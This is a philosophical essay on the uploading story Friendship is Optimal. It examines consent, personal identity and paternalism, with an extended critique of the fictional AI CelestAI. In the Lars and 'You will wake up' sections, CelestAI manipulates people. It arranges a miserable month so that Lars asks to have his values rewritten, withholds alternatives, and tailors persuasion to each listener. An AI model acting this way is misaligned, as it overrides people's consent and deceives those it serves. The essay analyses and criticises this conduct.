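Greg's doubt applies to every emigrant. Someone who sits down in CelestAI's chair may be agreeing to move to Equestria or agreeing to die, and CelestAI could describe the whole procedure accurately without telling her which. If it has misled her about a known fact, it can correct that by telling her the fact, but that isn't enough here, because two people who agree about what happens to every cell in her body can still disagree about whether she is alive at the end.

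### Síofra's decision

The question is central to *Friendship is Optimal: Caelum Est Conterrens* (the Latin is meant to mean "Heaven Is Terrifying"), a story by Chatoyance set in Iceman's world. Its heroine, Síofra Aisling, is a forty-six-year-old in Berlin who hates her job and loves *Equestria Online*. In the blurb, Chatoyance asks whether Síofra can hope to understand what emigrating means, and whether she can trust the AI that offers it.

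Síofra tries Equestria in virtual reality and makes friends there before she decides. She evidently also knows the standard worries about uploading, since she later assures herself that she isn't a copy, or a machine that behaves like a person but feels nothing. She finds the decision hard, then agrees in what CelestAI describes as a clear and firm voice.

Over the next ten hours, wires thinner than a blood cell grow through her brain and record its connections. Machines then freeze her body, shatter it into powder and set it aside for compost. CelestAI discards most of the recording, on the grounds that it describes what all human brains have in common, and runs the rest on its own improved version of those shared parts. It also repairs old injuries, including one from a bicycle crash that had halved her sense of smell.

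A pony called Lavender Rhapsody wakes up and asks, "Did I make it?" That night she asks CelestAI whether she is still herself. CelestAI asks for her current and former names. She gives both and says she remembers her whole life except the last few minutes. CelestAI tells her that she has answered her own question. Lavender agrees, and is ashamed of making such a fuss.

Lavender accepts CelestAI's test too easily. Suppose the wires had recorded Síofra's brain without damaging it. Lavender would wake up in the castle, while Síofra got out of the chair and walked home. Both would give the same name and remember the same bicycle crash, so their answers couldn't show which of them was the woman who had sat down. The test shows only that Lavender has Síofra's memories, which was not in dispute.

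The test also comes too late to inform Síofra's consent. Lavender can't remember giving it because the recording missed those minutes, so she has to rely on CelestAI's description of how brave she was.

### What might survive

In *From Carbon to Silicon*, Taveira (2025) argues that people can survive uploading. The thesis opens with a car-crash victim who has hours to live and two options. Doctors can scan her brain and upload her mind to a supercomputer that will control a new body without a brain, or they can attempt a dangerous transplant of her brain into such a body.

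Suppose that either procedure would work as planned. Whether she survives it depends on what a person is.

| What a person's survival requires | Brain transplant | Destructive upload |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, character and intentions that carry on | Survives | Survives |
| The same living brain | Survives | Dies |
| The same living human animal | Dies | Dies |

The first row is the psychological continuity view. Its supporters usually add that the later memories must come from the earlier ones in the right way, and they disagree about whether a scan qualifies. The other two rows are versions of the bodily continuity view. According to the last row, a transplant moves an organ from one animal to another, as a kidney transplant does, and the woman stays with her old body.

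The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that people should care less about which view of survival is correct. Imagine that surgeons put each half of a woman's brain into a different body, and that either half is enough to carry her memories and character. Two people wake up. She can't be both of them, since they are two people, and she has no better claim to be one than the other. So, strictly speaking, she hasn't survived. But if only one half had survived the operation, most people who accept the psychological view would say that she had. It would be strange if a second success were as bad for her as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is that somebody in the future is psychologically connected to her in the right way, whether or not that person is her. He thought almost anything could cause that connection, including a machine.

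A similar attitude appears among the story's readers. The Eldraeverse poster is content that most of humanity continues as "minds recognizably descended from their previous iterations", and descent is a looser relation than identity. A contributor to TV Tropes holds that every uploaded person is dead and that the ponies are copies who don't realise it, and suspects CelestAI of editing them so that they never ask. CelestAI wouldn't need to edit them, because a perfect copy of Síofra would feel like Síofra anyway, and when Lavender did ask, a short conversation satisfied her.

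If Parfit is right, Síofra knows everything important once she knows how the procedure works and what the pony will be like. Whether the pony will "really" be her is then mostly a question about words. But CelestAI is supposed to satisfy her values, and she may value being the one who wakes up, as a collector may want the original painting even though the copy looks the same. Parfit would think this a mistake, but CelestAI can't satisfy that value by deciding that she shouldn't have it.

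### Fast and slow uploading

The philosopher David Chalmers compared several kinds of uploading in a 2010 essay on superintelligent machines. CelestAI uses the destructive kind. In gradual uploading, a machine replaces the brain a little at a time with parts that do the same job, while the person stays awake.

Suppose CelestAI replaced 1% of Síofra's brain each month for a hundred months, and she went on working, arguing and sleeping as usual. It is hard to believe that she died in any particular month. If she survives the replacement over a hundred months, she could presumably survive it over a hundred days or a hundred seconds, and a fast enough replacement looks much like destructive uploading.

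An opponent of the view that uploading is survival can start from the version in which Síofra walks home, where the pony is plainly somebody else. If the machine had destroyed Síofra's brain instead, it would have removed the other candidate for being Síofra, but it is hard to see how killing her could turn the pony into her.

Each argument seems reasonable until compared with the other. Chalmers was much more confident about the gradual method and said he would be happy to upload that way. A supporter of the animal view could still refuse, because no animal is left by the hundredth month.

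The gradual method matters for consent because doctors are expected to mention the alternatives to a treatment. In Chatoyance's story, CelestAI's wires already imitate the form and function of living cells, so CelestAI could perhaps replace a brain slowly. If so, Síofra should know that before she chooses the ten-hour version. CelestAI would have a reason not to mention the gradual method, because someone halfway through a hundred-month replacement can change her mind.

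### What philosophers think

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world. Of those who answered the uploading question, about 27% accepted or leaned towards the view that uploading is survival, and about 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that it is death. The rest gave other answers, such as that they were undecided.

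About 44% favoured a psychological view of personal identity, so some of them must think that a person would not survive uploading even though identity depends on psychology. One likely reason is doubt that a computer could be conscious. The survey also included a question about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, which raises the copying problem without involving a computer. Opinion on that question was much more evenly split, with about 35% choosing survival and 40% choosing death.

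PhilPapers' *Survey questions* describes uploading only as "brain replaced by digital emulation", which could mean Chalmers's slow method or CelestAI's fast one, and it doesn't mention becoming a pony.

*The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* polled people interested in cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. It found that 43% of respondents claimed to care as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today, a result the write-up calls baffling. The survey's question is closer to Parfit's than to the philosophers', since it concerns what people care about. But calling the upload "the person they'll be" already assumes that they survive, so the figure is weak evidence of how they would answer if asked directly whether uploading is survival.

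### A risk and a disagreement

Nobody should treat the share of philosophers who think people survive uploading as the odds of surviving it. A surgeon who says that an operation kills one patient in ten has counted patients, and everyone agrees on what it means for one to have died. If CelestAI told Síofra that she had a 27% chance of surviving, it would be presenting a survey result as a survival rate. Uploading has the same outcome for everyone, so if the animal view is correct, it kills every person who undergoes it.

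The dispute over whether uploading is survival also leaves more to the person deciding. A patient who thinks a dangerous operation is safe is wrong, and her surgeon should correct her. If Síofra has heard the arguments and thinks that she goes wherever her memories go, nobody can correct her in the same way. She may be mistaken, but so may the philosophers who disagree with her. It therefore seems right for her to act on her own view of what she is, provided she knows there are other views and has had a fair chance to consider them.

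### "You will wake up in Equestria"

CelestAI may sincerely believe that Síofra will wake up in Equestria. Its honesty rule would then let it say so even to Hanna.

But the word "you" in "You will wake up" is disputed. Everyone who understands the procedure and grants that the simulation is conscious can accept that somebody will wake up in Equestria who remembers Síofra's life and thinks she is Síofra. "You will wake up" also implies that this person will be Síofra, which is the very thing Síofra is worried about, yet it sounds like part of the description.

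A defender could say that CelestAI is far more intelligent than any philosopher and may have worked out whether uploading is survival. It may instead have inherited an answer from its program. Hanna had to define which things count as humans whose values matter. If her definition counts an upload as the same human, CelestAI will treat uploading as survival however weak the arguments are, and its confidence will reflect how she wrote the definition.

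If CelestAI has a new argument, it can present it, but Síofra can't easily tell a good argument from one that merely persuades her. In the comments on Chatoyance's early chapters, Iceman accepted the criticism that the original story's CelestAI talks to everybody in much the same way, when it would obviously adapt. CelestAI could explain Parfit to Síofra and assure a churchgoer that the soul follows the memories, and both might be convinced even though the two accounts can't easily both be true.

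CelestAI may still give its opinion. Doctors do this, and a patient who asks "What would you do?" deserves a reply. A fair disclosure to Síofra would present the opinion as one, and it might go roughly like this:

"I will record your brain over ten hours and destroy it, and I won't keep most of the recording. A pony will wake up with your memories and believe that she is you. I think she will be you. Many people who understand all this as well as I do think you will be dead, and here is their best argument, in their own words. The ponies who say they survived can't settle the question, because they would say the same if they were copies. A slower method exists, which some of the doubters would accept. I want you to say yes, so I suggest talking to someone I didn't choose, and you can take as long as you like."

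CelestAI would also have to tell her about any changes to her values, which raise a problem of their own.

### Experimental surgery

People validly consent to other things under deep uncertainty. The first heart transplant patients couldn't know how long they would live, and neither could their surgeons. If they could consent, perhaps Síofra can too.

The comparison works well for a dying man. If he has a week left and uploading turns out to be death, he loses a week. He can accept that and still want to try, so his consent doesn't depend on anyone's theory of identity. Síofra is healthy and might lose forty years. She could still reasonably take the gamble. If she gives the psychological view even a 10% chance of being right and expects a thousand good years in Equestria, she stands to gain a hundred years on average. But she has to decide for herself whether to risk her life, and she can't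 do that if CelestAI has told her there is no risk.

The comparison fails over what later patients can learn. Suppose a new operation kills either half of its patients or one in twenty, and at first both seem equally likely. If the first five patients live, the chance that it is the deadlier kind falls from 50% to about 4%:

0.5⁵ / (0.5⁵ + 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.04

Happy ponies would exist whether or not uploading kills people, so their number doesn't change the probability that it does. The last person to emigrate knows no more about this risk than the first. Surgeons whose operations kill patients find out and stop, but CelestAI would never receive a complaint even if uploading were fatal.

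Organ donation is a closer comparison. In many countries, surgeons may take organs from a donor whose brain has permanently stopped working while a machine keeps the heart beating. Some philosophers and religious groups deny that such a donor is dead, and no further test would persuade them. New Jersey lets people refuse on religious grounds to be declared dead by this standard. A default with exceptions for those who hold another view is a sensible way to handle a disagreement that evidence can't settle.

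Nobody thinks donors of this kind could wake up, so they risk much less than Síofra does. Still, the comparison suggests that a dispute about death needn't prevent valid consent. Síofra worried about the right question, took her time and was apparently sober, so her consent is much stronger than Lars's. Its weak point is that CelestAI and the friends she had made in Equestria, who helped her reach an answer, wanted her to say yes.

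## Consent that rests on changed values

Unlike Síofra, Lars did not want to be a pony before he became one. By TV Tropes' account, his first month in Equestria, under the name Hoppy Times, is miserable. He then learns that CelestAI could have altered his mind to make him enjoy being a pony, and that he would have refused if it had offered this at the start. He asks why it didn't arrange for him to come to want the change. CelestAI stares at him, and Lars swears when he realises that it has done so.

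He asks for the alteration and gets it. From then on he spends most of his time drinking and having sex.

CelestAI has kept to its consent rule throughout. Lars may have wanted the change at the "fundamental level" the rule is said to require, since by then he was desperate to stop being unhappy. But he wanted it because of a month that CelestAI had arranged to make him want it.

### Why the rule protects so little

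Suppose that when Lars arrives in Equestria, he dislikes being a pony and objects to anyone rewriting his likes and dislikes. The consent rule protects his dislike for as long as he objects to the rewriting. But the rule doesn't stop CelestAI from wearing down the objection by giving him a bad month, because that doesn't count as altering his mind and so needs no agreement. Once he no longer objects, Lars himself gives permission to remove the dislike.

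Hanna could add a clause requiring CelestAI to get permission before it influences whether someone objects to being rewritten. Lars would refuse that permission too, but CelestAI could then work on changing his refusal. A further clause could protect that refusal, but every clause she adds would leave some other attitude that CelestAI may influence without asking. She could prevent this only by banning all influence without prior agreement, which would also stop CelestAI from asking for that agreement.

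Alterations can also build on each other. Suppose Lars's contentment with pony life starts at 0 on a scale of 100, and he will always accept a change of up to 10 points at a time but never a larger one. He would refuse a single change from 0 to 100, but he would agree to each of ten 10-point changes that together have the same result. By the time he agrees to the last one, he is already at 90, and the Lars who agreed to the first might have been appalled by what he had become.

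Reversing the change is much harder. After the alteration, Lars enjoys being a pony and presumably doesn't want to lose that. CelestAI would need his agreement to restore his old tastes, and it has no reason to seek it. The rule therefore protects his new values, which CelestAI wouldn't have changed anyway. CelestAI does have a reason to change values that get in its way, and for most people the rule only determines how long that takes. The exceptions are people like the last man on Earth, whom the rule protects because CelestAI can't persuade them.

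### An argument about Lars

Two readers argued about Lars on LessWrong, and one defended his right to stay as he was. This reader thought it acceptable to try to talk a man into anything, even murder, by telling him facts he didn't know, pointing out that his preferences conflict or giving him a new moral argument. But the reader objected to humming a tune that happens to make his brain malfunction and overwrite the preference. In this view, a man who changes his mind after an argument is still an acceptable continuation of who he was. The tune exploits a side effect of how his brain works, and the man it produces doesn't follow from the earlier one in the same way.

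Lars's defender thought that a man could like his life, like the fact that he likes it, and find no reason to change in any true statement. CelestAI should then leave him alone. Nobody has a duty to keep improving, and in a world without scarcity his stubbornness takes nothing from other people.

The other reader thought that banning the tune would achieve very little. People's preferences are never fully consistent, and a persuader can use each inconsistency to shift them slightly. The reader compared this to a word ladder, a puzzle in which you change one letter at a time, turning "cold" into "cord", "card", "ward" and finally "warm". A strong enough persuader could change Lars in the same way, through steps that each look like ordinary conversation. Nobody could define "hacking" a mind precisely enough to restrain something much cleverer than they are. And if both routes lead to the same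 Lars, the reader saw no rational reason to prefer either.

That last claim is the weakest part of the argument. A man can get to work as fast on a stolen bicycle as on one he bought, but the stolen bicycle's owner has a complaint. The distinction can also be useful without an exact definition. A judge can't say precisely when firm questioning of a witness becomes bullying, but she can still stop a barrister who screams.

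The word ladder is a better objection. Suppose Lars wants people to admire him and also wants never to do any work. CelestAI can truthfully tell him that these desires conflict, but that doesn't settle which one he should give up. If CelestAI spends the next week talking about how pleasant idleness is, he will probably give up on admiration. With equally true remarks, it could have persuaded him to give up idleness instead. Restricting a persuader to facts and arguments therefore gives less protection than Lars's defender supposed.

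Lars's defender also left out experience. A month of it changed Lars's mind, not an argument or a tune. Experience can give people reasons, as when a man who dreams of living on a boat finds out in a wet February that he hates it, but it can also mislead them. A piano teacher who plays her pupil a recording of himself discourages him but gives him a reason to practise. If she secretly puts his piano out of tune, she discourages him just as much without giving him a reason.

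The month could have been either kind of lesson. Perhaps any life as a pony would have made an unaltered Lars miserable, and he learned something true about himself. Even then, CelestAI taught him this after destroying his body, when he could no longer choose to stay human. If CelestAI could have made him comfortable but chose not to, the month was closer to the piano teacher's trick. CelestAI controls everything in Equestria, so it's hard to see why it couldn't have done better for a man who mainly wanted drink, sex and status.

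### Adaptive preferences and transformative experience

Philosophers have long worried about people who come to want only what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they were sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when it shifts to fit the available options through a process the person doesn't notice or control. He contrasted this with deliberately training yourself to want less, as a Stoic might. The fox's preference also tends to depend on his situation, so he may find that he likes grapes after all if someone lowers the branch.

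Martha Nussbaum developed the idea in *Women and Human Development* (2000), drawing partly on the lives of poor women in India. Women in one desert area were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but they didn't regard their conditions as unhealthy or feel angry about them until a government programme taught them otherwise. Nussbaum argued that a person's satisfaction is a poor measure of how well her life is going when she has never had anything better. She proposed judging people's situations by what they are actually able to do and be, such as living in good health or having a say in politics.

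L. A. Paul described a different problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences change what you care about most, and you can't know what they are like until you have them. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say it is wonderful and that you can't understand until you try it. But becoming vampires may have changed what they value, and it may change what you value too. Paul argued that you can't make such a choice in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and comparing how much you would value it. She suggested deciding instead whether you want to discover who you would become.

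Uploading fits Paul's description closely. Lars had never had hooves, and nobody could have made him fully understand what a month with them was like. His choice could have been reasonable under Paul's approach if he had been sober and had wanted to find out who he would become, but he evidently had no such wish.

Lars's request for the alteration is closer to an adaptive preference, but only on some accounts. His preferences didn't adapt during his month. If he had persuaded himself that hay was as good as steak, he would have resembled Elster's fox. Instead he saw clearly that he was unhappy and had no way home, and asked somebody to change his tastes. In Elster's terms, that looks more like the Stoic's deliberate training, except that someone else made the change and it took only an afternoon. Nussbaum's concern is more relevant, since CelestAI had narrowed the options he was choosing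 from.

Neither idea quite fits Lars's later enjoyment of being a pony. CelestAI can truthfully tell him beforehand that he will like it, so the change isn't mysterious in the way the vampire's bite is. His new taste is also more secure than the fox's, since he would probably turn down a human body if CelestAI somehow offered him one again. Elster's method of exposing an adaptive preference is to give the person the missing option and see what they do. This test would make Lars look like someone who simply prefers being a pony.

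### Being glad afterwards

If Lars is now glad that CelestAI altered him, perhaps his gladness justifies what it did. People often defend interfering with others this way, as when a parent makes a boy go to the dentist and expects him to be grateful when he grows up.

In *Justifying Paternalism*, Carter (1976) tried to turn this thought into a principle. Carter calls an act paternalistic if it coercively interferes with a person's actions or condition, mainly for the sake of their welfare. The person's actual consent can justify such an act, even if it comes afterwards. They needn't say anything, as long as they are disposed to agree if asked. Chwang, a later defender of subsequent consent, reports that critics found many faults in Carter's version.

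One difficulty is that the approval doesn't yet exist when someone has to decide whether to interfere. The boy's parent can only predict it. Chwang quotes a passage that describes a parent's restrictions as a "wager" that the child will later recognise their wisdom. This seems a good description of ordinary parenting, partly because parents can be wrong. The boy may grow up and tell them the years of violin lessons were a mistake.

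Any prediction CelestAI made about Lars's future opinion of being a pony could hardly be wrong, because CelestAI has the means to set that opinion.

Approval doesn't seem necessary for justified interference either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* discusses interfering with people whose decisions are substantially impaired. If you stop such a person from crossing an unsafe bridge and he later condemns you for it, you were still right to stop him, provided you didn't know at the time that he would object. His condemnation only makes it wrong to stop him again. On this view, your justification depends on what you could know when you acted. CelestAI does badly by this standard, because it knew that Lars would refuse the alteration if offered it at the start, so it delayed the offer.

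Harman (2009) raises a more general doubt in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. In one example, parents could have their deaf baby treated so that he can hear. They might reason that they shouldn't, because in twenty years they will love their deaf son as he is and be glad they didn't make him into someone with a different life. Harman accepts that they could reasonably be glad. But their gladness would come from their attachment to the son they have, so it doesn't show that leaving him untreated is the better choice now. If they had him treated, they would become just as attached to a hearing son and be glad about that.

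The same comparison applies to Lars. He is glad after CelestAI uploads and alters him, but he might also have been glad to escape and stay human. His later gladness is therefore no reason to prefer either life over the other. It is a reason not to leave him as an unaltered pony, because as one he was unhappy and wanted to change. So his approval supports the alteration at the end of the month fairly well, since he could no longer be human by then, but it gives almost no support to the steps that led to it.

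### Weighing earlier and later selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that if your values will change, you should choose by a weighted average of what your past, present and future selves value, so that neither your present nor your future values automatically take priority.

Suppose the human Lars values staying human at 50 and living as an altered pony at 0. If he stays human, his future self will value that life at 40, because money keeps getting less useful. If he uploads and CelestAI alters him, his future self will value that life at 100. Let *w* be the weight he gives his future self and 1 − *w* the weight he gives his present self. Staying human then scores 50(1 − *w*) + 40*w*, or 50 − 10*w*, and becoming an altered pony scores 100*w*. Uploading scores higher if *w* is more than about 0.45, so Lars should upload if he weights the two selves equally.

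But CelestAI sets the 100 when it alters Lars. If it makes him adore being a pony and value that life at 1,000, uploading wins as soon as *w* exceeds about 0.05. Lars would then have to upload even if he gave his future self's values very little weight, because that self would value the life so highly. Pettigrew allows people to give some selves less weight than others, so Lars could give almost none to a self that CelestAI had designed. But he would need a reason for discounting that self that doesn't apply equally to the self he would become by getting married or changing jobs.

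Pettigrew's proposal is also about how a person should choose for himself. A woman may decide that her retired self matters more than her present one and save half her salary. Her bank can't make that decision and move the money for her, even if she would be grateful at seventy. Lars could likewise have chosen to give the contented pony's opinion heavy weight, but CelestAI had no authority to make that choice for him.

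### Upbringing

The simplest objection to relying on Lars's later approval is that the act produced it. If a pill's only effect were to make people grateful for having swallowed it, slipping it into someone's tea would still be wrong. Her gratitude wouldn't justify it, because she would feel grateful no matter what she had thought of the idea beforehand. If approval could justify the act that caused it, anyone able to control what people approve of could justify doing anything to them.

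A defender of CelestAI can reasonably reply that parents and teachers also shape the people who later approve of them. A woman who is glad that her school taught her to read judges this with a mind formed by years of reading. If that ruled out her approval, no adult could endorse their own education. So the fact that an act helped cause someone's approval of it can't be enough to discredit that approval.

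Upbringing differs from what happened to Lars, though. A small child has few settled values, and her parents can't avoid giving her some, since even leaving her entirely alone would shape her, and very badly. Lars was an adult who already had tastes, and CelestAI could have left them as they were.

Education also leaves people able to turn against it. The woman who learned to read can read books attacking her school, and plenty of people grow up to resent how their parents or teachers treated them. Because some people condemn their upbringing, it is some evidence of a good upbringing when others don't. When an upbringing removes this ability, most people are suspicious of the resulting approval. If a sect teaches its children that all doubt comes from the devil and keeps them away from outsiders, their praise for their childhood as adults is poor evidence that it was a good one.

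### Telling the cases apart

When consent rests on changed values, its validity seems to depend mostly on whether the earlier self would have accepted the process, given a full description of it, and whether the later self could still have disapproved.

The earlier self has to judge the process of change rather than the result, because people often change for good reasons in ways they would once have rejected. A young man from a bigoted family may be horrified by the idea of marrying a foreigner, but willing to go to university, meet people and listen to them. If he then changes his mind, nobody has wronged him. For Lars's consent to pass this test, he would have had to accept a plan to get him drunk, turn him into a pony and let him suffer until he asked for new tastes. He would very likely have refused, since before he uploaded he was furious at CelestAI just for calling him by his pony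 name.

| Case | Would the earlier self accept the process? | Could the later self disapprove? |
|---|---|---|
| A child learns to read | She has no settled view | Yes |
| A smoker takes a drug to stop wanting cigarettes | Yes | Yes |
| A young man's views change at university | Probably | Yes |
| Someone slips a woman the gratitude pill | No | No |
| CelestAI brings Lars to ask for the alteration | No | Perhaps |

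The answer for Lars is "perhaps" because CelestAI altered him to enjoy being a pony, and he could enjoy it while still resenting how he became one. He had seen through the arrangement just before he asked to be altered, so that request was better informed than his drunken agreement to upload. His position is also roughly that of Greg, the maimed soldier. CelestAI was probably right to alter Lars once he was trapped and miserable, but he can still complain that it trapped him. It is less clear whether he will ever want to, since people can find it hard to stay angry about what led to a life they love.

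The tests have limits. A fanatic who refuses to listen to anyone outside his movement would reject even the process of hearing an argument, yet putting a leaflet through his door seems harmless. The lack of the earlier self's acceptance is therefore a strong objection to rewriting someone's mind or arranging his misery, but a much weaker one to telling him something true. CelestAI could also interfere with the test by influencing the earlier self first. This is the regress again, and the only way to stop it is to ask the Lars who existed before CelestAI began to influence him. Lars's defender on LessWrong similarly said that overwriting a man's objection to being overwritten doesn't make the rest acceptable. Lars's earlier self is fairly easy to find, but a girl who has played *Equestria Online* since she was six may not have one.

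CelestAI could have asked Lars much more fairly by offering to alter him for a week and then restore his old tastes, with a single agreement covering both changes. Once restored, Lars would remember the week and could decide whether he wanted to live like that. This would remove some of the difficulty that Paul describes, because Lars would know what the altered life was like and would judge it by the values he started with. He might have said yes at once, or he might have remembered enjoying himself enormously and still not wanted to be that pony, as a man can remember a drunken evening with pleasure and decide to stay sober. The offer would have been fairest before he gave up his body, when he could still have refused and gone home.

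## Whether a satisfied person can still be wronged

CelestAI never made Lars that offer. A defender could admit this, along with the drink and the miserable month, and still deny that CelestAI wronged him, because he now has a life he loves. The defence goes like this:

1. CelestAI wrongs a person only if it makes that person worse off.
2. How well off a person is depends only on how far the world satisfies their values.
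3. Equestria satisfies uploaded people's values more fully than their lives would otherwise have done.

So CelestAI hasn't wronged the people it uploaded.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The argument also proves more than most of CelestAI's defenders would want. It doesn't depend on whether Lars agreed, so it would equally excuse CelestAI if it had sent robots to drag him to the chair, provided he ended up as satisfied as he is now.

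### Wrongs that do no harm

The neighbour who sleeps on your sofa already counts against the claim that only harm can wrong people. In 2006, the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein invented a more careful intruder, a stranger who lets himself into your house with tools that don't damage the lock. He spreads his own sheets over yours, puts on a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas, and naps in your bed without you ever finding out.

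Courts have dealt with cases of this kind. In *Dougherty v. Stepp* (1835), reprinted in *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man took a surveyor onto someone else's unfenced land and measured part of it, claiming it as his own. He didn't mark a tree or cut a bush, and the trial judge held that this wasn't trespass. The appeal court disagreed, holding that every unauthorised entry is a trespass and that what the trespasser does there may affect only how much he has to pay. But it added that the law infers some damage from any such entry, if only to the grass, so perhaps the judges weren't entirely comfortable with a harmless wrong either.

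Consequentialists, who judge acts or rules by their results, think these cases matter only because similar acts usually cause harm. Most strangers who break into houses steal things or frighten people, so everyone is safer if people treat all such entries as wrong. Someone with this habit will disapprove of the tidy napper too, even if the napper does no harm.

A similar argument defends some harm principles, which say that the state may forbid only what harms other people. Ripstein aimed his example of napping in a stranger's bed at John Stuart Mill's harm principle. But Edwards points out in *Harm Principles* that the literature contains many such principles and that many objections apply to only some of them. If a principle lets the state ban any kind of conduct that usually causes harm, the state can ban napping in strangers' beds, including naps that harm no one.

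The consequentialist explanation has trouble accounting for why you would be upset if you found out. You might lie awake over it, but you wouldn't if a plumber had come in with your permission and left equally few traces. You are upset because you think the stranger had no right to come in, so your distress can't be what made the intrusion wrong.

If interfering with people without permission is wrong only because it usually turns out badly, it's hard to see why it would be wrong for someone who can reliably tell when it will turn out well. Rules for humans can leave out this exception because humans who think they can tell are so often mistaken, but CelestAI is much less likely to be. A consequentialist who applies this explanation consistently should say that CelestAI wronged nobody it satisfied, and that the doctor who secretly gave blood to a patient who had refused it did nothing wrong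 if the patient lived and never knew. Some consequentialists accept both conclusions.

One could also defend the link between wronging and harm by counting frustrated wishes as harm. You wanted nobody in your bed, so the stranger made you slightly worse off by lying in it. But suppose that before he lies down, he notices and repairs a gas leak that would have killed you that night. You are now far better off than if he had stayed away, but you could still object to his being in your bedroom while thanking him for the repair.

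Someone who smells gas and breaks into your house to save you is excused if you were asleep, but not if you had met him at the door of your isolated cottage, understood the danger and told him to go away. A defender might compare CelestAI to this rescuer because it uploaded people to benefit them, but Lars was hostile and more or less told it to go away. So the claim that only harm can wrong people is probably false, and the argument that satisfied people haven't been wronged fails for anyone whose consent was invalid, however well off they are.

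### Satisfied values and good lives

How well off the emigrants are still affects how serious their complaint is, and their well-being depends on what makes a life good for the person living it. According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain matter. According to desire theories, people do well when they get what they want, even if they don't know they have got it. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people even if they don't want them.

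The argument's second premise is a rather broad desire theory. A woman who gives her sister a kidney may satisfy her own values better than if she had kept it, but she would not think the operation was for her own benefit. Many desire theorists therefore count only a person's desires about her own life toward her well-being. If they are right, what CelestAI does to the aliens may frustrate David's values without making him worse off.

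Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked what matters to people besides how their lives feel. He imagined a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank without knowing it. He thought people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things as well as experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. Finally, the machine would limit them to a world that other people made up.

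In a later version, Nozick asks what we would wish for our children. Few parents would want a son to live happily while the critics who praise his paintings laugh at him behind his back and his children secretly detest him, even if he never found out.

These examples are aimed at hedonism. A desire theorist can agree with them, since most people want real friends and real achievements. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that some people want to plug in, and a desire theory implies that they would be better off in the tank. Nozick would reject that because he says contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it, which contradicts the claim that welfare depends only on a person's own values.

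### The experiments

Many philosophers thought Nozick's experience machine had refuted hedonism, partly because they assumed that nearly everybody would refuse to plug in. Most people do refuse, but perhaps for the wrong reasons.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by telling students that their whole life so far had been a simulation and asking whether they wanted to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that he told some nothing about their real lives, some that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and some that they were really millionaire artists in Monaco. Only half of the Monaco group chose to unplug, although nearly all of them should have if people simply valued reality.

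De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes a demonstration in which researchers randomly gave students a mug or a chocolate bar and let them swap for free. Only about 10% swapped, although random assignment should have given far more of them the item they liked less.

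In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) points out a flaw in De Brigard's test. The test makes the machine the status quo, so status quo bias favours staying in it. The groups were also small, with at most about two dozen students each.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove the bias altogether. He asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose which of the two to live in for good, and he will forget having chosen.

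Rowland gave 81 people a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes life feel much better but leaves the person's view of the world intact.

| Situation | Who tested it | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Boris, equally happy either way | Rowland | 10% |
| Nozick's original machine | Weijers | 16% |
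| Short version of Nozick's machine | Hindriks and Douven | 29% |
| Already inside, real life not described | De Brigard | 46% |
| Already inside, real life in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| Pill | Hindriks and Douven | 53% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine | Weijers | 55% |
| Already inside, real life in prison | De Brigard | 87% |

Some of the variation comes from people who ignore the instructions. About a third of those who refused the original machine in Weijers's test ignored them, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Guido Löhr checked whether philosophers do better and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found similar imaginative failures in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did. One philosopher explained his choice by saying that his girlfriend would be sad. The philosophers' answers to different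 versions were only slightly more consistent than everyone else's.

Status quo bias evidently affects the answers, but it may not be the main influence. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) breaks down the difference of about 40 percentage points between responses to Nozick's machine and to the first Boris case. Removing irrelevant details accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and dividing Boris's past between machine and reality for 12. Only the last change targeted status quo bias alone, although choosing for a stranger probably weakens the bias too.

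Some of the "bias" may also be reasonable. Basil Smith argued that people may want to stay where they are because they want to keep their friends and home, which is not irrational.

Rowland's result suggests that people care about reality when they don't have to give up any happiness for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who picked reality said that it made no difference. A better objection is that when both lives are equally happy, someone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should pick it, just as you would accept a free lottery ticket. So the 90% who picked reality might each value it only very slightly.

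All this most likely means that most people value contact with reality, but many would give it up for enough happiness or to avoid something terrible. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, goes further, as the title suggests, and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning. But Second Life's users meet other real people there and can log off, so their experience is weak evidence about floating alone in a tank and better evidence about life in Equestria.

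### How Equestria differs from the tank

Emigrants know that they live in Equestria, and they live among other minds if simulated minds can be conscious at all. A pony who learns to bake really has learned to bake, and one who sits up all night with a frightened friend really is kind. Nozick's objection that a person in the experience machine has no definite character therefore doesn't apply to them.

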